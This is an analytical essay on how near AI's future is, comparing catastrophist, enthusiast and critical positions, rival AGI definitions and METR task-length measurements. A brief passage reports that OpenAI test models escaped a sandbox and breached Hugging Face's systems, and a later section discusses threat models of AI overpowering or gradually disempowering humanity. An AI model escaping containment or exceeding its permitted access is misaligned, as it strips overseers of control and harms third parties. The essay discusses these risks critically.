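# How near AI's future is: catastrophist, enthusiast and critical positions, and what each implies about responsibility

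## The three positions and where the distinction comes from

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) has been about how soon something momentous will happen, or whether it already has. Three positions recur. Catastrophists hold that advanced AI may soon cause a disaster that threatens civilisation or human survival. Enthusiasts hold that advanced AI will bring great benefits and that people should hasten its arrival. Critics hold that attention should go to the harms AI is already causing and to the companies and institutions behind them. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) distinguishes the positions by how near each group thinks AI's future is. Catastrophists see it approaching fast, enthusiasts see it approaching fast but think it could come faster, and critics think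 a problem-ridden AI future is already here.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote three texts from 2023 that illustrate the positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in *Time* magazine: "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wanted large AI companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". In response to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors wrote that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary and pointed to the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies.

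The three claims are surprisingly compatible. Someone may believe that AI already harms workers, that it will cure diseases, and that a later version could escape control. The labels therefore describe positions rather than people, and one person may hold parts of several. A critic also need not be a sceptic, someone who doubts that AI is as capable, or advancing as fast, as its promoters claim. A critic may think a system is powerful and object to what its owners do with it.

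### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work humans can do. Definitions differ, and the choice between "most" and "all" can change a forecast by years. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues define AGI strictly, as a hypothetical system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

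In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. In January 2024, *Time* reported that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, thought AGI was possible in four or five years, and that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, expected human-level AGI in two or three. Nobody can check such a forecast when the date comes unless the forecaster has said what would count as AGI.

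Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers of present harms also use the term more broadly, for dangers that are existential for particular people or communities. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses an existential risk and have quite different events in mind.

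In ordinary speech, people use "responsibility" in two senses without distinguishing them. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for something that has happened. If a hospital's software misreads a scan, for example, someone may owe the patient an explanation and perhaps compensation. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent something in the future, such as a regulator's duty to see that the next version of the software is safe. A person can have either without the other; the regulator, for instance, may have had no part in the first error.

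### The study of 31 texts

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues studied how people with a public platform were presenting AI and how that affected politics. They collected 31 English-language texts, including blog posts, interviews, manifestoes and papers, written mainly for general readers. Most came from the year after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers added some earlier works that participants in the debate were still citing. The writers were prominent commentators on technology, including computer scientists, developers, investors, economists and journalists. The researchers classified 13 texts as enthusiast, 10 as catastrophist and 5 as critical, and the other 3 presented several views.

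They first read the texts closely for recurring themes. Then they examined the assumptions behind each theme, comparing most of them with findings from AI research and considering the political consequences of people accepting each one. This analysis produced four themes.

On human nature, both enthusiasts and catastrophists compare machine and human intelligence as if they lay on a single scale. They also speak of "humanity" as one body that AI will affect equally, which hides how much more exposed some jobs and groups are than others. On agency, the capacity to act intentionally, their texts often present AI as developing by itself and people as merely reacting, which obscures the role of the engineers and executives who make the decisions. The two camps disagree on economics. Enthusiasts want unrestricted competition, while catastrophists want regulation, though in the researchers' reading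 only a kind that deals with existential threats and ignores more specific problems such as the effects on labour.

The three-part formula comes from the last theme, time. Catastrophists and enthusiasts both describe AI as a break with everything before it, leading to damnation in one case and salvation in the other. Critics tend to see AI as a continuation of existing discrimination and exploitation. They can call the future "already here" because, on their account, there was never a threshold to cross. They doubt that the date of some future event is the thing to argue about, so they aren't proposing one between the catastrophists' and the enthusiasts'. When Garibay-Petersen and colleagues place the critics "somewhere in between" the other two in their introduction, they therefore describe the critics' position on time poorly.

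### Experience and expectation

The study's theory comes from Reinhart Koselleck's *Futures Past* (2004), the English translation of a book the German historian published in 1979. Koselleck, who studied how political words change meaning, distinguished between experience and expectation. Experience is the past as it remains present to people, including what they remember and what earlier generations and institutions have handed down. Expectation is the future as people anticipate it now, in their hopes, fears and calculations.

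Two centuries ago, by Koselleck's estimate, peasants made up as much as 80 percent of the population in many parts of Europe. Their harvests depended on the weather, parents taught children the necessary skills, and new tools spread too slowly to upset anyone's way of life. Farmers' expectations fit their experience, because they could expect their grandchildren to live roughly as their own grandparents had. People living amid the inventions of the industrial age were confident that science would bring a new world, but could not work out from past experience what it would contain. For Koselleck, this widening gap between experience and expectation defines the modern sense of time.

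Political language changed with it. "Republic" had long named a form of government that people knew. In the 1790s the philosopher Immanuel Kant made the republic a goal for all mankind and called the movement towards it "republicanism", a new word. Even a monarchy such as Prussia could take part in that movement. Liberalism, socialism and communism followed. Koselleck calls these "concepts of movement", and Garibay-Petersen and colleagues call them "mobilising concepts". People use them to describe a future and recruit others to bring it about, and can promise much because they have little experience to limit what they promise. As Koselleck puts it, "The lesser the experience, the greater the expectation". He also retells a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is visible on the horizon, and a listener looks up "horizon" in a dictionary and finds that it is an apparent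 line which retreats as one approaches it.

Koselleck sorts political words by how much past experience they draw on. The German *Bund*, a league, came to mean a lasting institution only after cities and other parties in the late Middle Ages had made many successful sworn agreements. Kant's *Völkerbund*, a worldwide league of peoples, had no precedent. Among AI terms, "spam filter" is like *Bund* because it names something people have already used, while "superintelligence" is like *Völkerbund*. "AI" covers both kinds, since its meaning, as Garibay-Petersen and colleagues note, ranges from narrow algorithms to AGI. A speaker can therefore use the success of working products to make a forecast seem more credible.

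Talk of a future might help to produce it. Koselleck held that making a forecast already alters the situation from which it arose. For AI, the most plausible route is competition. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in an inevitable transformation creates pressure to get there first, and a government or investor under that pressure will pay for the computers and researchers that bring the transformation closer. The catastrophist case is more awkward because Yudkowsky describes a future in order to prevent it. His warning may stop a project, or it may persuade a general that the technology is worth getting first.

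Koselleck remarks that concepts of movement both give people responsibility and relieve them of it, because the promised future is supposed to create itself. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues apply this to AI. An executive can accept a forward-looking duty to guide AI well and still decline to answer for having built it, on the ground that it was coming anyway.

None of this settles whether a given forecast is true, and Koselleck's own examples count against using his theory to debunk forecasts. When people first took up the words "republicanism" and "democracy", the words went beyond anything they had experienced, but people gained that experience once republics and democracies came into being. Showing that AGI is an empty promise rather than an early description of something on its way requires separate evidence about the technology. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues offer some, but much of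 it concerns GPT-4 and other systems of that period, which later systems have far surpassed.

### A parallel division

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) identify nearly the same three groups, but sort people by how they assess the risk of AI. They call the groups existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. They use Sheila Jasanoff's concept of the "sociotechnical imaginary", a publicly shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology are meant to make possible.

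Oldenburg and Papyshev took one manifesto-style text from each group: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. MIRI and DAIR were prominent organisations in their fields. Andreessen represented the accelerationists as an individual because they seldom form organisations. The table summarises the study's findings on its four dimensions.

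| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence with the wrong goals disempowers or kills humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development | Growth without limit, driven by technology, ends material scarcity | Technology serves marginalised communities, which may refuse harmful systems |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival; whoever controls superintelligence gains only briefly, and then everyone loses | Markets, ambition and risk-taking; regulators stand in the way | Solidarity and shared authorship; researchers pay the communities that take part |
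| Science and technology | A source of great progress and possible destruction, which AI itself comes to drive | The answer to every material problem | Never neutral; community needs should set the direction |
| Who can change the course | Governments acting together through a global "off switch" | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Grassroots movements and affected communities |

The last row matters most for responsibility, because each text gives different people the power to act. The two studies also disagree about the critics. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues find that the critics do not treat AI's course as fixed, while Oldenburg and Papyshev find a version of that idea in all three of their texts, including DAIR's. The first study uses five texts to represent the critical camp and the second uses one, so the disagreement may come only from which texts they chose.

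### Whether views fall into camps

Closely reading a small, hand-picked sample can uncover what a writer takes for granted and whether a rival assumes the same thing. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues could show this way that enthusiasts and catastrophists, who agree on little else, both treat AI as unprecedented. But the method can't show how many people hold a position, or whether the chosen writers are typical of those who do. The 13 enthusiast texts against 5 critical ones reflect the researchers' selection, not public opinion. Neither study could have discovered the camps, because in both the researchers chose texts to represent them. They acknowledge much of this. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues concede that the division draws artificial boundaries, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot.

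The camps differ depending on the question used to sort them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups experts' views on what advanced AI would lead to into three doctrines: the first to build it will overpower all rivals; humanity will probably lose control of it and face extinction or permanent disempowerment; or it will take over many human tasks without remaking civilisation. The second is recognisably catastrophist, but none of the three is about present harm. Fisher and Severini use two groups, "transformationalists", who think AI will inevitably change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it, so Yudkowsky and Andreessen would both be transformationalists.

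Bristow and colleagues object to sorting people into camps at all. They mainly criticise the opposition between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", but their argument applies to any scheme with only a few categories. People disagree about whether intelligence is measurable, whether AI companies hold undemocratic power, whether developers can steer the technology, whether it is dangerous to publish models openly, and much else, and many hold combinations of views that match no camp. The usual labels also leave out security specialists, open-source programmers, regulators and people outside the rich countries. The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are misleading too, because "near-term" problems such as discrimination will last for the foreseeable future, and the "long-term" problem of controlling AI may do serious damage within a decade. Bristow and colleagues also worry that sorting people into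 exclusive groups makes conflict worse and hides what they share, including support for many of the same policies.

This seems right as a description of people, but it is a weaker objection to dividing claims. We can examine whether catastrophe is near without deciding who belongs to which group, as long as we don't treat an argument against one claim as an argument against everything its holders believe.

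A much larger body of material supports part of the objection. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several large language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. On existential risk, 82 percent of the pairs conflicted, compared with 37 percent on employment and 26 percent on AI's effects on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about jobs were therefore mostly not contradicting each other. However, the podcast favours scientists and technologists, so its guests don't represent the public, and these researchers too began by sorting conclusions into optimistic and pessimistic.

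Koçak and colleagues also looked at what kind of premise divided the speakers. Values and definitions, such as what counts as real human connection, played an unusually large part in disagreements about relationships. Disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. They give the example of the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

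## What it would mean for AI's future to have arrived

Someone who says AI's future has arrived may be talking about a capability, use, harm or a loss of human control. A capability arrives when a system can do something for the first time, whatever anyone then does with it. Use arrives when many people and organisations come to rely on the system, which may take decades or never happen. Harm arrives when the system, or the way people build and use it, leaves someone worse off. Control is lost when people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do.

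Capability can come well before use. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software by itself, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a limited set of business customers would get it at first. Systems with little capability can also cause harm. A welfare office may wrongly stop a family's payments because it scores claimants with a formula too crude for anyone to call intelligent.

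"AGI is here" and "the harm is here" can each be true without the other. A laboratory might build AGI and keep it isolated, where it hurts nobody. Companies might also sell systems that fall far short of AGI but do a great deal of damage. People who confuse the two claims take doubt about AGI as a denial that AI hurts anyone. The claims are still related, because a more capable system can cause kinds of harm that a weaker one can't.

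In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists the incident among the reasons for growing public worry. OpenAI lost control of particular models for a while. Catastrophists fear a permanent loss of control over AI systems in general, and one incident can't establish that this has begun.

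### What interest rates can show

Economists can look for the arrival of AGI without examining any AI system. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that AGI's arrival should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Rates rise because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms that expect fast growth want to borrow. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. If the economy were about to grow by 10 percent a year, as some heads of AI companies suggest it could, real rates would be near 10 percent.

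Real rates are nowhere near that. They have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. Halperin also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin takes this to mean that investors had hoped for more from the models.

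This is decent evidence that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon, but weak evidence about capability, because a system might match people at every mental task while cost, law or habit kept firms from using it. Investors may also be wrong. Halperin also has a more everyday reason for thinking AGI hasn't arrived. GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, moved his old playlists to another music service, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

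### The argument that machines already have general intelligence

The most careful case that the capability has arrived predates Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. The four co-authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science.

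They begin with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and give it two dimensions, breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but doesn't qualify because it has no breadth.

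Next they drop requirements they think people impose only on machines. According to Johnson's account for their university, UC San Diego, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a brain does or surpass human beings. No one is perfect or masters every field, yet we still consider people generally intelligent.

The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is the ability to hold an adequate conversation. In a test at the same university in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair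 because few humans reach it.

To infer intelligence from performance, we use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. A student who solves unfamiliar physics problems, drafts a sensible contract and explains a joke might have memorised all of it, but intelligence explains the results better. We draw that conclusion without looking inside the student's head. Chen and colleagues say we should judge machines the same way, by accumulating evidence from many tests and treating no single one as decisive.

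Their article answers ten objections. The most consequential is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. If so, the models should fail on truly new problems, a prediction that later events can test. The linguist Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, concedes that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. This is a problem for the authors, but also for anyone who is confident that the models only recombine patterns.

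Another objection is that language models have no goals of their own and act only when someone prompts them. Chen and colleagues agree, but deny that this matters for intelligence. An Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately whenever asked would be intelligent, they argue, even if it never started anything. Will Conner, commenting on the article under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, replied that general intelligence might well include forming new goals in new situations, in which case the oracle is intelligent but not generally so. The difference matters in practice because an oracle and a system that pursues its own aims would be dangerous in different ways.

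Critics also say that intelligence needs a body. The authors reply that we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, another reader, noticed that the authors defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then dismissed the tasks that involve moving about as a human-centred bias.

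The deepest criticism in that discussion comes from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who questions the inference from behaviour to intelligence. A big enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, would converse perfectly without understanding anything. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we also know that the person has a human brain and grew up among other people. Similarly, we can recognise fruit in a grocery at a glance, but we should look harder once we learn that somebody has been making imitations. Maudlin therefore considers how engineers built a language model to be relevant evidence, and doesn't think it is prejudice to use it.

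### The reply

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered in *Nature* and then published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what "AGI" means. They trace the term to a tradition that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. High scores on set tests don't establish that ability, particularly when companies train their models on material resembling the tests.

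They also argue from psychology that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, and that the difference shows when circumstances change. In an experiment published in 1964, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people in general. Quattrociocchi and a different group of co-authors had compared language models with people at judging the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but where evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models went on classifying confidently.

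Models had already solved some mathematical problems, including several posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, attribute these solutions mainly to fast search and recombination of known techniques. They note that some of the Erdős problems had stayed open because hardly anyone had worked on them. They also say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and need people to set their tasks and correct them.

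### What AI has done since

One part of that reply is now hard to defend. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and a computer checked every step. The problem had not stayed open because mathematicians had overlooked it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) places the proof within a ten-day period that also brought major results about the difficulty of algebraic computations and solutions to several problems in combinatorics, some of them found by a 16-year-old running AI on a laptop. All this can still be called recombination, but much human mathematics also recombines known techniques, and the label no longer helps us predict what the models will fail to do.

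The remark about human help has held up better. According to VentureBeat, people still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. Success there is weaker evidence that AI can judge a doubtful news source.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize foundation, is a better test of flexibility. A player gets no instructions and must explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players. The test comes close to measuring the competence in unfamiliar environments that Quattrociocchi and colleagues asked for.

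ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on these games in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that uses OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory. In the standard set-up, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. In the other, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and it condenses old material when the record grows too long.

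OpenAI was already complaining about the standard set-up before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move because the software discarded its reasoning. When the software kept the reasoning and condensed old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48 percent.

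Which of Astra's scores is more useful depends on the question. The 99.9 percent was achieved under conditions more like a human player's, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and because a future AGI ought to cope with them. The higher score is better for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game at all, and the lower one for comparing it with a rival's model. People can therefore cite one score to claim that AGI has arrived and the other to deny it.

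In the more favourable set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. It still declines to call Astra AGI because the games are small, their rules never change and each has a fixed goal, unlike much of what people do.

All this makes Chen and colleagues' claim easier to defend now than when they made it. But they made it in February, about the models of that time, and Astra can't make it true in retrospect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5, a model at least as recent as those they discussed, scored 0.4 percent in the standard set-up on games that ordinary people can finish. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were right to ask for flexibility, and Astra has since shown a good deal of it.

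Their argument about mechanism is harder to test. Asked whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him that a machine was intelligent, Maudlin said no. On that view, no proof or game score can show that a machine is intelligent. Whether results are enough is a real question in the philosophy of mind, but mechanism matters to the dispute about how near AI's future is mainly where it helps us predict failure, because a machine that designs a weapon or a vaccine has the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

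### The declarations of 2026

While academics argued over definitions, three prominent people in the industry announced that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, did so in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang accepted this definition and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Later he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

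Andreessen, the investor whose manifesto represents the enthusiasts in Oldenburg and Papyshev's study, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that several companies' models had crossed the threshold at about the same time, early in 2026. TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* gives his threshold as AI that is "as smart as a person". His evidence was that he nearly always got better answers from AI than from almost any expert he could reach. One of the models he named was GPT-5.5, which could barely play ARC Prize's games. A model can answer questions better than most experts and still do badly at these games, because finding one's way in an unfamiliar game is a different ability.

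Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded. Earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had said he was 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI, which he described as AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. When Astra came out, he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left others to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called the concept "blurry" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

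Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, this time without hedges or a definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest is a reason to want a definition from him, though it doesn't make him wrong. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison by a research association, found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted one.

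On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory could keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer with the present methods of aligning and monitoring them, while Huang was promising 400,000 more chips. Pachocki had led the research behind the model Huang was celebrating, so the two probably largely agreed about what it could do. People can accept that a capability has arrived and still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down.

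### Whose abilities a machine must match

Much of the disagreement is about which human to measure AI against. Two co-founders of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, give very different answers. Legg uses a scale, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes its lower point, "minimal AGI", as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expects a gap of three to six years between the two. Under the test he proposes for reaching the goal, a system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weakness. In September 2026, he called the declarations by Nvidia's and OpenAI's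 executives premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Hassabis reserves the term "AGI" for something like Legg's upper point. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and that he meant "all". The system should be able to think up an important conjecture, not just prove one. It should also be able to produce a theory like Einstein's general relativity and invent a new kind of art, as Picasso did. Hassabis would add skilled control of a body.

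Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis falls short of this standard, because Bernhard Riemann supplied the conjecture. The candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory, produced in the same ten days in November, is nearer to what Hassabis has in mind, if physicists find that it holds up. The obvious objection is that no human being meets the standard either, since even Einstein did not found a school of painting. Hassabis answers that human brains have managed each of these things, so a machine with the full range of human abilities should too. That is a coherent aim for a research programme, but it measures one machine against the best of the whole species, whereas Chen and colleagues measure it against a person.

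Others set an intermediate threshold. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and co-authors, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten cognitive domains such as reasoning and memory. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent on this scale, with a severe weakness in long-term memory. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by the work a system can do.

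| Definition | What the system must do | Whom it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Be "as smart as a person" | Unstated |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Build a company worth $1 billion, if only briefly | A successful founder |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | The workforce |
| Chen and colleagues | Perform well across many domains | An individual person, often an expert |
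| Hendrycks and co-authors | Show versatility and proficiency in ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | Anyone learning something new |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks people typically do | Most people |
| Hassabis | Show every human cognitive capability, including major discovery | The most gifted people in history |

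Two of these definitions conflict. ARC Prize makes efficient learning the essence of general intelligence, while Chen and colleagues consider it irrelevant. They say a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. Joscha Bach, a researcher who took up the idea of AGI early, agrees with ARC Prize. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent machine shouldn't have to read the entire internet. In the same article Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says AGI came with the first large language models. He distinguishes generality from skill, and thinks those models were general though not yet good at much.

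Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, observes that AI systems' abilities are jagged, far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. Today's systems have therefore met some definitions of AGI while falling well short of others. The spread of definitions would matter less if systems improved evenly, because they would then meet them all at about the same time. Toner thinks the term has stopped being useful and recommends naming the specific milestone one cares about, such as AI that can carry out all of AI research without people, or AI that could keep itself supplied with power and chips. Each milestone is tied to a consequence, which makes it more useful to a government than a verdict on whether a model is AGI.

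### A catastrophe without a date

Toner's milestones are still events that someone could notice happening, but some researchers describe a catastrophe that might contain no such event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, an advanced system causes a sudden disaster, for instance by escaping control and overpowering humanity. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure software, mass surveillance and economic disruption accumulate and make one another worse. They erode society's ability to recover until it collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed.

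*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over economies and governments without any machine rebelling. It argues that these institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some leverage even where the law gives them none. That leverage shrinks as AI takes over the work. A government that draws most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to heed its citizens, much like some governments that live on oil revenue. A firm that replaces its staff may simply be keeping up with its competitors, and each such decision can be sensible for whoever makes it, but together these decisions could leave people without the means to change course.

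If either account is right, the harms that critics document could be early stages of the disaster that catastrophists fear. Kasirzadeh's account doesn't require superintelligence, so a sceptic about AGI could accept it.

Neither process has an obvious starting date. The threshold is vague, because no single job's automation turns an influential public into a powerless one. A real point of no return may also be invisible at the time. The last year in which a fishing ban could have saved a stock of cod looks much like the year before it, and biologists may identify it only after the fish have gone. A gradual catastrophe could therefore be under way before anyone could tell.

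That possibility deserves attention, but it is too easy to assert. Almost any bad news about AI fits it, and so does a long stretch of good news. To make it testable, its defenders have to say what they would expect to see if it were not happening. One possible test is the share of national income that people earn from work, which should fall steadily if Kulveit and colleagues are right. Another is whether a harmful system stays withdrawn after a regulator withdraws it, and whether the people it hurt recover what they lost. Even numerous harms do not accumulate if people keep undoing them. It would be worrying if each correction took longer than the last, or if officials had stopped attempting corrections because too much depended on the systems at fault.

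## How fast AI is advancing and how well its pace has been forecast

Catastrophists and enthusiasts both assume that AI is improving quickly. Critics don't need that assumption, but a faster pace would still leave regulators and courts less time to deal with each new product. How fast AI seems to be advancing depends on whether one looks at what the best systems can do or at what people and businesses gain from them, and by late 2026 the two differed widely.

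### The length of tasks AI can complete

The most widely cited measure of AI capability is the "time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers proposed it because it was unclear what a high score on an AI test meant in practice. They measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

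METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI model then makes six attempts at each task. The researchers fit a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

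P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so the horizon is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time.

People often misread a model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes them several times faster. It still can't do everything a professional does in two hours at the office. METR's testers start each task with as little context as a new hire, and an employee who knew the project would need less time. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

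Horizons grew from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. An update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. In January METR (2026) had calculated longer doubling times of 196.5 days for the period since 2019,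 which is less than a fourfold increase per year, and 130.8 days for the period since 2023.

The individual figures are rough. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because a test can't put an upper limit on the ability of a model that solves nearly all of it. Lee pointed out that the apparent acceleration early in the year might therefore have been a statistical artefact. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration by fitting several curves to past scores on four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted scores that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

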